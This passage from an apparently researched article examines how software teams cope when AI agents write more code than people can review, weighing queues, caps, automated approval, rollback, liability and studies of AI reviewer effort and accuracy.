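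But they measured quality by "review smells", which are signs of a poor review process, rather than by defects. The increase came mainly from one smell, which occurs when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. Among human reviewers, this may mean that an author hears only one colleague's opinion, but any project that runs one AI reviewer on every change will have the smell automatically, even if people also review those changes. Relying on one model could still leave the same blind spots in every review, though the smell doesn't measure that.

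The speed figures can also mislead, because they divide waiting time by the number of lines changed. This makes reviews of larger changes look faster, and reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes. A two-day wait is ten days per thousand lines for a 200-line change but five for a 400-line one. However, the share of reviews that took more than two days also fell, so part of the improvement is probably real.

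### Why accepted comments don't measure missed defects

OpenAI's 52.7 percent figure covers only the comments the reviewer made, so it doesn't reflect the defects the reviewer missed. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects. One reviewer posts 40 comments, and authors act on 21 of them. Another posts 150, and authors act on 79. Both have an acceptance rate of about 53 percent. But if each accepted comment fixes a different defect, the first reviewer missed 79 defects and the second missed 21.

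Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of precision. An author may accept a harmless suggestion because an agent can make the edit in seconds, or ignore a correct warning because the release is due that afternoon. If agents respond to most comments, the acceptance rate could rise even if the reviewer hasn't improved.

Trębacz and colleagues tested recall on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. They acknowledge that this test can't reveal defects nobody had found. They also report that fewer merged changes now need follow-up fixes, which is a more relevant measure, but they give no figure or comparison group.

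A company could estimate missed defects by auditing a random sample of the changes its reviewer passed. The reviewer in the first section's table rejected 80 wrong changes and passed 830 changes, 20 of them wrong. If experts thoroughly examined 200 of the 830, they would find about five wrong ones, which suggests roughly 20 misses in all and a recall of 80 percent. Because that estimate rests on only about five wrong changes, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent. The audit would take 150 hours at 45 minutes per change, and it would not count defects the experts also missed. The company could instead plant known defects, which would require fewer changes but measure recall only for the kinds of defect it planted.

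## What organizations do when checking falls behind

Suppose the online shop's developers start using agents and send 14 changes a day to a reviewer who can check 10. Until the shop adds review capacity, it can let the other four wait, refuse them, give agents only work that needs little checking, let software approve changes, release changes in a way it can undo, or ship the extra four unchecked.

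### Letting changes wait or turning them away

Letting changes wait keeps the miss rate the same, and it works well when the overload is temporary. After one week at 14 changes a day, 20 are left over, and if arrivals then fall back to eight a day, the reviewer clears the backlog in ten working days. If arrivals stay at 14 a day, the backlog reaches 260 after a 13-week quarter, and a new change waits 26 working days. By then the code around it has changed, and the author may have to redo the work. Waiting that long is still reasonable if a mistake would do far more harm than the delay.

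Refusing changes stops the backlog from growing. Inside a company, the simplest rule is to cap how many pull requests each developer may have open. With a cap of three, an agent can't submit a fourth change while three are waiting. The company loses whatever the refused changes were worth, though developers will presumably hold back the least valuable ones.

Open-source projects receive changes from strangers, and some have written rules about the use of AI in those changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78 percent allow AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent require human involvement, and 51 percent require contributors to disclose their use of AI. In 2026, the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, voted to reject a ban on AI-assisted contributions, keep disclosure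 voluntary, and make contributors responsible for reviewing and testing what they submit (Smith, 2026, *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*).

The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also described their own conditions for reviewing an agent's change. Before they start, 67 percent want the change to pass its automated tests, 57 percent want a clear description, and 42 percent want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Sixty-five percent delay reviewing changes with vague, generic descriptions, and 13 percent review agents' changes last. These are survey answers, and reviewers may behave differently in practice.

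Of the 171 respondents who gave usable answers when asked what team rule they would change, 37 percent wanted a policy on which uses of AI are acceptable. A third wanted a rule requiring evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a rollback note for a database migration. Only 18 percent proposed limits on volume, such as a cap on each contributor's open AI-written pull requests or an end to unsolicited ones.

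Limits on volume may stay effective longer than the other rules. Agents can already write clear descriptions and get tests to pass, so requiring these will stop fewer and fewer changes, whether or not the code is correct. A cap of two open pull requests still works as agents improve, unless people get around it with extra accounts.

Entry rules burden newcomers most. In a study by Pinto and colleagues, cited in the survey, casual contributors made up 49 percent of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote less than 2 percent of the commits. A project that turns them away loses little code now but may lose some future maintainers. The survey's respondents seemed aware of this. When they suspect that a newcomer has submitted AI output and won't stay, 56 percent ask the person to show that they understand the change, while only 13 percent close submissions that look like unedited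 AI output.

### Confining agents to low-risk work

A team can also give agents tasks that take less time to check. Respondents to the same survey said how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, an AI-written change that had passed its tests. Seventy-four percent would probably accept a small cleanup, 67 percent a documentation update, 20 percent a refactor, and 5 percent a change to login or security code.

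If six of the shop's 14 daily changes are cleanups and documentation that take ten minutes each to review, and the other eight take the usual 48 minutes, the reviewer needs 444 minutes of her 480-minute day, so she can just keep up. By limiting agents to these small tasks, the shop gives up whatever they could have contributed to larger features, which may be most of their value. The restriction also depends on somebody sorting the tasks correctly, since a "small cleanup" in the checkout code can change who gets a discount. It makes most sense for a team new to agents, or one with a lot of routine work that nobody has had time for.

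### Replacing human approval with automated checks

In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Kerner also reports that 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The two groups must overlap, so in many organizations AI review supplements human review rather than replacing it.

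Skipping human review has become easier. By September 2026, GitHub's AI assistant Copilot could approve pull requests as well as comment on them (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the LeadDev survey, already ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review. Its chief executive told Kerner that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

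The largest published example is Meta's automated review system, RADAR, which handles selected changes of low to medium risk. Houck reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The median change closed 3.3 times as fast. Engineers reverted these changes about a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But Meta selects safer changes for RADAR, so they would probably cause fewer incidents than the rest even if nobody reviewed them. To measure the effect of the automated review itself, Meta would have to send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two groups.

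Some companies use AI reviewers to enforce particular requirements. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) describes how Cloudflare does this with its written engineering standards. Datadog, a monitoring company, receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. According to AAIF, a foundation for open-source AI agent software, Datadog has an AI reviewer that looks only for reliability risks. A narrow reviewer is easier to evaluate than a general one, but its approval doesn't show whether the code is correct in other ways, such as whether a discount rule handles gift cards properly.

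Automated approval also means nobody has read the code. A Place for Mom, a referral service for senior care, built a software platform with agents and a ten-stage AI review process, and merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months. One of its principal engineers told AAIF that the result is "comprehension debt", where an engineer can now ship in two hours what used to take two days but may not understand the code well enough to fix it at 2 a.m.

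### A project whose author stopped reading the code

Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes an unusual project, ShellSyntaxTree, in which agents write the code and the author rarely reads it. The program breaks typed commands into their parts. Stannard's AI assistant, Netclaw, which has thousands of active installations, uses the result to check whether a command matches a pattern the user has already approved. If ShellSyntaxTree parses a command incorrectly, Netclaw could run something the user never allowed.

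Stannard gives three conditions that make this possible:

1. The scope is narrow. The program identifies a command's structure and does not judge whether the command is safe. If a command is too complex to analyze, the program reports that.
2. Checking is cheap. Stannard collected thousands of commands from Netclaw's logs and specified how the program should read them. Agents can test a new version against all of them in under a minute.
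3. Feedback is fast. Stannard also runs Netclaw, sees new failures within a day or two, and adds them to the tests.

Stannard still reads the guide for programmers who use ShellSyntaxTree and checks whether Netclaw prompts for unnecessary approvals. Stannard spends the time on specifications and examples instead of code. Stannard thinks most software doesn't meet these conditions, and that people should read most AI-written code. Applications with user data, passwords and connections to other systems are much harder to check with little effort.

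The second condition may be weaker than it looks in this case, because the test commands come from ordinary use or imitate it, while an attacker would look for a command that nobody has used before. A reviewer might also miss such a command, but a fuzzer or a security specialist could search for one. The three conditions seem sufficient for a program that plays no part in a security decision.

### Releasing changes that can be undone

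A team can release a change to a small share of customers first and restore the old version if problems appear, instead of checking the change more thoroughly before release. This limits the damage and requires no time for reading code.

Releasing a change to a small share of customers first catches only defects that show up during the trial. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day, and a defect overcharges one order in 500. A one-day release to 1 percent of customers covers about 100 orders and has an 18 percent chance of including an overcharge. A release to 10 percent raises the chance to 86 percent, but it also overcharges about two customers on average. Somebody also has to notice the defect, and the gift-card hole would at first look like a rise in sales.

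Some defects appear only under unusual conditions. In July 2026, Microsoft released a fix for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 office services, with a bug that made them lock up under a certain type of load. According to Woodruff's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026), the bug was in production worldwide for over three months before the outage in November. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked the failure to AI. A trial on 1 percent of traffic might never have produced the load that triggered the bug. Undoing a change after three months is also harder, because later changes may depend on it.

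Rolling back a release restores the old code, but it doesn't restore deleted records or make leaked passwords secret again. Rollback also gets harder as the volume of changes grows. If a release contains 40 changes and errors rise, the team has to undo all 40 or find the bad one by repeatedly removing half of the suspects, which can take six trials. Relying on rollback instead of careful reading therefore works well when defects show up quickly and the team can repair the damage, as with a page layout, but poorly for payments or database migrations.

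### Why firms might ship unchecked code

Shipping code unchecked saves all the time review would take. If the shop releases its four extra changes a day unread, and one in ten is wrong, escaped defects rise from 0.2 a day to 0.6. Skipping review is clearly reasonable for a prototype or a script that its author will run once, because the person who takes the risk also bears the harm.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will also do it when the harm falls on others. Their paper presents a theoretical model of the whole economy, not a study of software companies. The argument runs as follows:

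1. Automation keeps getting cheaper. The cost of having an agent do a task is H / (K × (A + P)), where H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private data. Everything in the denominator tends to grow.
2. Verification doesn't get cheaper as fast. Its cost is w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before a mistake would show, and S is the expert's experience. Experts gain experience through routine work, which agents are taking over, and the wages of scarce experts may rise faster than their efficiency.
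3. Firms gain by shipping anyway. A firm uses agents wherever they cost less than people, but verifies the result only if that costs less than B, the most it is willing to pay for checking.
4. Firms don't bear all of the harm. Some of it appears only after the firm has collected its gains, and some falls on other people, so firms set B too low.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that a shortage of verification "does not stop deployment", but leads firms to deploy work that nobody has verified.

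Suppose a change is worth $500 to the shop, has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and would do $2,000 of harm if it were. A review costs $80 and catches 80 percent of wrong changes, so it prevents $160 of harm on average. But if customers bear three-quarters of the harm, the review saves the shop only $40, and the shop is better off skipping it. The shop is also better off shipping the change unreviewed than holding it, since it gains $500 and its share of the expected harm is $50.

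### How well the argument holds up

**Cheaper AI review.** The claim about verification costs is weakest for AI review. Cloudflare's AI reviews cost about $3.25 per change. At that price, the shop in the example would recover the cost of review if it caught 6.5 percent of wrong changes. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to replace human review with AI review, and they call this a trap because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. In their model, agents' work drifts from human intent much faster under AI review than under human review, but they assume the size of this effect rather than estimate it.

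Where human review costs too much, the alternative to AI review is no review at all. An AI reviewer that shares half of the author's blind spots can still catch other defects, but it does harm if the team feels reassured and drops its other checks or ships riskier changes. Cheap AI review therefore probably provides a partial check on a lot of code that would otherwise be deployed unchecked, though few organizations have measured what share of defects it misses.

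**Liability.** In the model, a firm chooses the verification budget B that minimizes

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × N

where C(B) is its spending on verification, N is the amount of agent work it deploys, s(B) is the share it verifies, and τ is how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. The factor ℓ is the price the firm pays for the harm. If ℓ is zero, the firm spends as little as it can. As ℓ rises, it verifies more. In the shop's case, the $80 review becomes worthwhile once the shop bears half of the harm.

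Liability also has to fall on someone inside the firm who can act on it. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it, and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48 percent of respondents chose the person who requested the change and 14 percent chose the person who approved it. If a company hasn't decided who is accountable, nobody may feel responsible for paying for the review.

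**Customer demands.** Customers could refuse to buy unverified software, but Catalini and colleagues think they usually can't tell it apart from verified software, so cheap, careless work drives out careful work. Many sellers couldn't show them the difference either. In the LeadDev survey, only 22 percent of respondents said their organizations track escaped defects, and 24 percent said their organizations track no review metrics. A bank that buys software can demand an audit or compensation for failures, but someone placing a $120 order with the shop can't. Customer pressure should therefore work best in sales to large organizations.

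Rollback, the ability to undo a change, makes unverified deployment more likely but less harmful. If the shop can notice a defect early and limit the harm to $200, the $80 review prevents only $16 of harm on average, so skipping it is the right choice even if the shop bears all the harm. Rollback does little about harm that stays hidden for months, which is the kind the argument is mainly about.

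The conclusion is too strong as a description of 2026. In Chen and Stratton's data, the time from submission to approval rose by 56 percent after firms adopted agents, so a shortage of checking did delay changes. But at the company He and colleagues studied, output doubled as automated reviews and approvals without comment became more common, which is closer to what the argument predicts. The model also assumes that only verified work adds to output. Nine of the shop's ten unread changes would work, so shipping them is more attractive and less damaging than the model implies.

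Catalini and colleagues also propose that firms cap the expected harm from unverified work and limit how much agents do to stay under that cap. For example, if one in 50 low-risk changes is wrong and a team can tolerate one extra escaped defect a month, it can ship 50 such changes a month unread. The team has to audit some of those changes to learn the true error rate.

### Approval rules after outages

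An outage that stops orders harms a retailer immediately, which gives it good reason to tighten its rules. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, accessing their accounts or seeing prices.

Reports of Amazon's response conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times story based on internal documents, one of which described a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with AI assistance. According to the story, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all such changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026), and said that only one of the incidents was related to AI and none involved AI-written code. Wharton reports that Amazon attributed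 that one incident to an engineer acting on inaccurate information.

Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a temporary tightening and includes Amazon's denial that every AI-assisted change needs senior approval. A rule that applied only to certain systems or for a limited time would be consistent with both the leaked documents and the denial, and it would be easier to sustain than a blanket rule. If a senior engineer covers five juniors who each submit six changes a week, and spends 45 minutes on each change, approvals take 22.5 hours a week. Under that load, many seniors would start to skim, and their approval would add little verification.

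### Whether people should still review every change

Houck, of the developer research company DX, and Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed on a panel and then in writing about what to do when checking falls behind. Both oppose having a person read all the code or automating review without changing anything else.

| | Houck | Laycock |
|---|---|---|
| Normal route for a change | A person reviews it, unless it belongs to a carefully selected low-risk group | Nobody reviews it, unless there is a particular reason to |
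| Changes that need a person | Those where judgment and accountability matter most | Major changes to architecture, sensitive security boundaries, changes that could do widespread damage, unfamiliar parts of critical systems, and anything the team is unsure about |
| AI reviewers | They should do routine checks so that people can concentrate on the rest | They shouldn't simply take the human reviewer's place in the same process |
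| How knowledge spreads | Partly through review | Through pair programming, design sessions and running the software together |

Houck thinks teams have caused much of the overload. In a 2016 study of 911 Microsoft developers, only 26 percent said they always wrote a detailed description of a change. Houck therefore wants teams to make smaller changes, describe them better and set aside time for review before they turn to AI. But Houck also cites research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7 percent of their time on review, or under three hours of a 40-hour week. The median respondent in the *Level Up!* survey already spent six to ten hours, so better habits would have to save a lot of time to reach that level.

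Laycock argues that if every line of code is queued for a senior engineer, the process is wrong, and that engineers need to understand "systems, not diffs". Laycock prefers design sessions to code review, but they don't obviously save time. A half-hour session with four people takes two person-hours, while reviewing one change takes about 45 minutes. The session saves time only if it covers several changes or prevents a bad one. A team that drops mandatory review and never holds the design sessions gets the benefits of neither.

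Both proposals depend on recognizing which changes need a person's attention. Kerner reports that 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. The discount rule is a dozen lines long and passes its tests. Under Laycock's approach, it might never reach a reviewer, although a colleague at a design session could have asked about gift cards. Houck's approach would send it to a reviewer only if the shop had decided that changes to prices are never low risk.

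A team that reviews changes by default wastes 45 minutes when it misjudges a harmless one, but a team that skips review by default may ship a serious defect when it misjudges a dangerous one. That favors Houck's default for payments and personal data, at least while teams are poor at sorting changes by risk. Laycock's suits code like Stannard's, where a wrong change fails a test that is easy to run or does little damage. Some readers thought Charity Majors, a co-founder of Honeycomb, was telling everyone to abandon code review immediately. In Majors (2026), *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, she writes that she isn't recommending that, but that she didn't choose the example at random.

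## How deep a review should go

When a team decides to review a change, it also has to decide how much work the review should involve. The depth of an AI review depends on how much of the codebase the reviewer reads, whether it runs the code, how long it reasons, and how many times it repeats the review. More of one doesn't make up for too little of another. For example, a reviewer that sees only the dozen new lines of the online shop's discount rule can't know that the catalog includes gift cards, however long it reasons.

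### Reading beyond the edited lines

Most early AI reviewers read only the edit and perhaps a few lines around it, which is the fastest way to review. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. For example, a reviewer that sees only an edit to a discount rule might warn that the subtotal could be negative, when another file already prevents this. The comparison doesn't show the separate effects of reading more and running code, because the reviewer gained both abilities at once.

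The extra material has to be relevant. Some of the reviewers tested for *AACR-Bench* (2026) received snippets picked from the repository by an automatic search. The snippets often had little to do with the problem in the change, and the reviewers did about as well as they did without them. They reliably caught only what was visible in the edit, such as spelling and style errors. *AACR-Bench* favors agents that look things up as questions arise. For example, an agent reviewing the discount rule can search for everything the shop sells, while a search for text that resembles the edit may return an old summer sale banner.

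*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) surveys other systems that supplement the final edit with call graphs (maps of which functions call which), similar past changes or earlier review comments. It concludes that the final edit alone may not be enough for review. These systems mostly reconstruct context at review time, so they can't recover what the code's author considered and rejected while writing it.

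The delivery company DoorDash runs a "scout" model before its main reviewer. On 105 test cases, the pair found 504 real issues, while a single pass by a different model found 164. Recall weighted by severity was 53.6 percent for the pair and 30.7 percent for the single pass. The number of findings tripled while weighted recall rose by only three-quarters, so many of the extra findings were probably minor. The single pass was also much cheaper. Because the main reviewers were different models, the figures don't show how much of the difference came from the scout.

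### Running the code

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the tradeoffs between running code and only reading it. Running code shows how it behaves, but each change needs a working environment, and weak tests may not separate good changes from bad ones. Reading alone takes less effort but is less reliable, and the code's style can influence the reviewer's judgment.

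Reliable test results help a reviewer a great deal. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six AI reviewers received a benchmark's official test results instead of unchecked evidence. Five rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. The paper also cites a study in which telling two models that all tests had passed made no significant difference to their verdicts.

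A new change at work has no official tests for the behavior it adds, so the reviewer has to write its own, and these can be wrong. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) filters out some bad tests by running each one on the old code first. One of its examples is a Django issue about inconsistent permissions on uploaded files:

1. A model reads the issue and the patch, and writes a test that expects the permission code 644.
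2. The test runs on the old code and fails, because the old code sets 600. The test can therefore detect the problem.
3. The test runs on the patched code and passes, so the system accepts the patch without asking a model for a verdict.

This procedure confirms that a test responds to the change, but not that the test expects the right answer. A test that wrongly expects the shop's discount at exactly $100 would fail on the old code and pass on the faulty new code, so the system would accept the error. A correct version of the rule would fail the same test.

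### What a higher effort setting buys

A reasoning model's effort setting controls how much it thinks, uses tools and writes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured what reviewers gain from higher effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 agent-written Django patches at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Opus is the most expensive of the three and Haiku the cheapest.

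All 90 patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues first labeled a patch wrong if it failed the stricter SWE-ABS tests. After collecting the reviews, they checked every label against written rules and changed 11, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Each reviewer could read the issue and the whole repository, run code and write tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix. It was told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

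| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
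| Haiku | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Shen and colleagues preregistered the Opus part, publicly filing their predictions and planned analysis before the main reviews began. They correctly predicted that reviews at high effort would accept fewer wrong patches than those at low effort, and that medium effort would come within 15 percentage points of high. They also predicted that medium would cost at least 30 percent less than high, but it cost only 20 percent less (comparing geometric means).

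The results for Sonnet and Haiku are exploratory, because Shen and colleagues decided to apply the same three tests to them only after collecting the data. Haiku clearly did better at high effort than at low, while Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Medium effort cost 39 percent less than high for Sonnet and 51 percent less for Haiku, but for both models the data don't rule out that medium is more than 15 points worse than high.

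Low effort did badly partly because Opus sometimes barely checked the patch. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews it did no thinking, and it accepted all 18 patches, six of which were wrong. It ran no tests in 23 of the 90. Low effort's few false alarms are therefore less impressive than they look, since a reviewer that approves without checking never rejects a correct patch.

By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of the known serious issues even with a small computing budget, and that a bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But they tested it only on known issues, while every patch in the Django study had survived a test suite. Extra effort probably matters more for defects that are hard to find. In the Trębacz study, cutting the budget also reduced recall faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

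### The price of one more defect caught

The marginal cost per defect is the extra cost of a higher effort setting divided by the number of additional wrong patches it catches. Over 90 reviews with Opus, moving from low to medium effort cost $4.55 more and caught 11 more wrong patches, or $0.41 each. Moving from medium to high cost another $2.30 and caught one more.

These prices are low partly because 61 percent of the patches in the sample were wrong. A team whose changes are mostly correct pays for many more reviews per defect found. Shen and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS tests reject 16.7 percent of the agents' Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. At that rate, each additional defect caught costs about 3.7 times as much.

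| Model | Low to medium, in the sample | Medium to high, in the sample | Low to medium, if 16.7% are wrong | Medium to high, if 16.7% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | $0.41 | $2.30 | $1.50 | $8.40 |
| Sonnet | $0.12 | $0.30 | $0.44 | $1.08 |
| Haiku | $0.02 | $0.05 | $0.06 | $0.19 |

For Opus, the returns fall steeply above the medium setting. Shen and colleagues conclude that medium is a sound default for Opus and that high suits the smaller models better. But $8.40 is still a low price. It equals about five minutes of work by an engineer who costs $100 an hour, and an escaped defect usually takes much longer than that to fix. A team with 1,000 changes a month would save only about $26 by choosing medium over high, and the median review took less than a minute at either setting.

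The stronger reason to stay at medium is that high may not catch more wrong patches. The two settings disagreed on only three, two caught only by high and one caught only by medium. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from high being 11 percentage points better to 6.5 points worse. At the favorable end, each extra catch would cost about as much as it did between low and medium, but at the other end, the team would pay more to catch fewer wrong patches.

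Haiku at high effort rejected 27 wrong patches, nearly as many as the 29 Opus rejected at medium effort, for about 8 percent of the cost. The data are not enough to tell whether the two are equally good. Haiku also raised four false alarms to Opus's two, and two of its 90 verdicts were unusable. The table counts unusable verdicts as rejections, so a team would need a way to handle them. At medium effort, Haiku rejected a fifth of the correct patches, and the price table doesn't include the time people would lose on those.

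### How much a review gate improves the code

Suppose a team receives 1,000 patches that pass their tests, of which 167 are wrong, and merges only what Opus accepts at medium effort. With the error rates above, Opus rejects 88 of the wrong patches and accepts 79. It also rejects 48 of the 833 correct patches and accepts 785. So about 9 percent of the accepted patches are wrong (79 of 864), compared with 16.7 percent without a reviewer.

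High effort lowers that to 8.8 percent. At low effort it is 12.5 percent, and at the weakest setting, Haiku at low effort, it is 14.3 percent. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, a third of the patches Opus accepted at medium effort would also be wrong.

Halving the number of wrong patches for less than ten cents a change is worthwhile for code that nobody would otherwise review. It is a much weaker reason to stop other checks, since one accepted patch in 11 is still wrong. The paper's conclusion that no setting is a strong gate is more convincing than a favorable one would have been, because Zax Shen develops an agent tool that uses this kind of gate.

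### Whether the wrong patches were really wrong

The study's main weakness is that a patch can fail a strict test without breaking anything the issue asked for. For each wrong patch that failed a test, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the issue requires the behavior the test checks. It answered yes for six patches, no for 32, and unclear for 14. The other three wrong patches had no failing test because reading the code had shown them to be wrong.

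Without the 32 doubtful patches, the accuracy findings no longer hold for any model. Opus accepts 13 of the remaining 23 wrong patches at low effort, 9 at medium and 8 at high. It still accepts fewer at higher effort, but with so few patches the difference could easily be chance. The remaining data also can't show that medium is about as good as high.

If the 32 patches are in fact correct, extra effort looks less useful. Opus would have rejected 10 of 67 correct patches (15 percent) at low effort and 17 (25 percent) at both medium and high effort. Going from low to medium would have caught four more wrong patches but rejected seven more correct ones. In that case, much of the effect of extra effort was to make the reviewer stricter.

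The truth is probably somewhere in between. The official fix handles the behavior in question, and users may depend on that behavior even if the issue doesn't mention it, just as the shop's request never mentioned gift cards. The judge, Opus, was also one of the models under test. If it accepted a patch because it treated something as not required by the issue, it may well have done the same when judging. People would have to repeat the judge's coding to settle the question.

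The written comments are consistent with the idea that the reviewers' understanding of the requirements differed from what the tests checked. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong. Altogether, 163 of the 290 raised a specific functional concern. For these patches, the reviewer had read deeply enough but needed a different rule for deciding whether to accept. A team could send accepted changes to a person whenever the reviewer names such a concern. Nobody yet knows how much work this would create, because Shen and colleagues didn't count how often reviewers raised such concerns about correct patches they accepted.

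Of the 27 false alarms, in which a correct patch was rejected, 18 still pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has.

Opus's memory of the official fixes may also have distorted the results. For 38 of 67 issues, it could reproduce every line of the fix that wasn't already in the issue text when given only that text, so it had probably seen those fixes in training. At medium effort, it accepted 64 percent of the wrong patches for these issues and 27 percent for the others. It may have passed patches that looked similar to the fix it remembered, or these issues may have been harder. A company's private code has no published fixes to remember, so Opus's miss rate there could be higher or lower.

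### Reading the same change several times

A team can also run the same reviewer several times and reject a change if any run finds a serious problem. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this on short Python functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written. Of these, 110 passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 passed both. The reviewer, a version of GPT-5.6, read the specification, the visible tests and the code.

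One reading flagged 10.7 percent of the defective functions and about 4.5 percent of the correct ones. Eight readings together flagged 30.0 percent of the defective functions, but also 16.0 percent of the correct ones. The gains shrink with repetition, although the eighth reading still flagged another 1.9 percent of the defective functions.

Dong reports that pooling several readings raises the false-alarm rate by roughly one percentage point for every 1.7 points of recall gained. Because correct code usually far outnumbers wrong code, the extra false alarms can still outnumber the extra defects caught. Among 1,000 functions of which 100 are wrong, one reading catches about 11 and raises about 40 false alarms, while eight readings catch 30 and raise 144. Each extra defect caught therefore comes with more than five extra false alarms, all of which someone has to check. Pooling makes sense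 for code where a missed defect would do serious harm, but an ordinary team would soon learn to ignore its reviewer.

Dong's rule lets any single reading block the code. Merging the readings into one report may produce fewer false alarms, because the merging step can drop a doubtful finding. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a model merged several reviews of the same change in this way. Single reviews were inconsistent, and merging several runs of one model markedly raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

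More reviews don't necessarily lead to better code. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), an agent wrote solutions to programming problems and revised them once after review. The share of final solutions that passed the tests was 77 percent with one reviewer and 75 percent with two independent reviewers, a difference within the noise. Neither did clearly better than no review. Asking for a second review in the same session can lower precision, which fell from 26.2 to 21.0 percent in *Cross-Context Review* (2026).

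Repeating a review can help only if the verdicts differ. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at high effort, none of its verdicts changed, so combining the reviews would have caught nothing new. Some of Dong's reviewers also gave nearly the same answer every time, because they ran with a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. For one of them, eight reviews caught only 1.8 percentage points more than a single review. Before paying for repeated reviews, a team could run its reviewer twice on the same 50 changes and count how many verdicts differ.

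Money may be better spent on a stronger model with more reasoning than on repeated readings by a weaker one. In Dong's data, four readings by GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort caught 32.7 percent of the defective functions and flagged 10.7 percent of the correct ones. Eight readings by the GPT-5.6 reviewer had about the same recall but raised more false alarms. The model and the reasoning effort both changed, so either could explain the difference.

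In both Dong's study and the Django study, some requests didn't fully specify what the code should do. Model raters judged that the task description left the behavior open in about 77 percent of the defects that Dong's reviewers never found. Rereading the description can't supply a requirement it leaves out. Describing more exactly what the reviewer should judge also changes the errors it makes. In a test on scientific code, the original task described a whole problem, although the code was meant to solve only one step. When Dong rewrote the task to describe that step, the share of correct programs flagged fell from 68.7 to 36.0 percent. But the number of defects missed in every reading by two kinds of model rose from 7 to 19 of 81, so the clearer task also made the reviewers more lenient.

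## How early to review

Many of the defects that Dong's reviewers never found came from task descriptions that left the intended behavior unspecified. Someone could have specified it before the agent wrote any code. A team can check the specification, the plan, the agent's intermediate steps, the finished change before merge, or the running software, and different errors are visible at each point.

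### What is visible at each point

| Point of checking | Errors visible | Errors not yet visible | No longer cheap to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Missing or ambiguous requirements, such as whether gift cards count | Bad designs and coding errors | Almost nothing |
| Plan | Misread requirements, a second promotions module, missing tests | Coding errors | Very little |
| Intermediate steps | A wrong turn, such as editing the wrong file | Whether the parts work together | Work that followed the wrong turn |
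| Finished change | Coding errors, such as "at least 100" for "more than 100" | Effects of real traffic and real customers | A wrong design, because someone has to review its replacement |
| Running software | Failures in actual use | Harm that builds up slowly or looks like success | Lost money, leaked data, and code that depends on the defect |

Errors of intent exist from the start and may not get easier to notice until customers run into them. A reviewer can see the gift-card problem as easily in the request as in the finished code, but only if they think of gift cards. Coding errors appear only once the agent has written the code. Staged release reveals the remaining errors only after some customers have encountered them.

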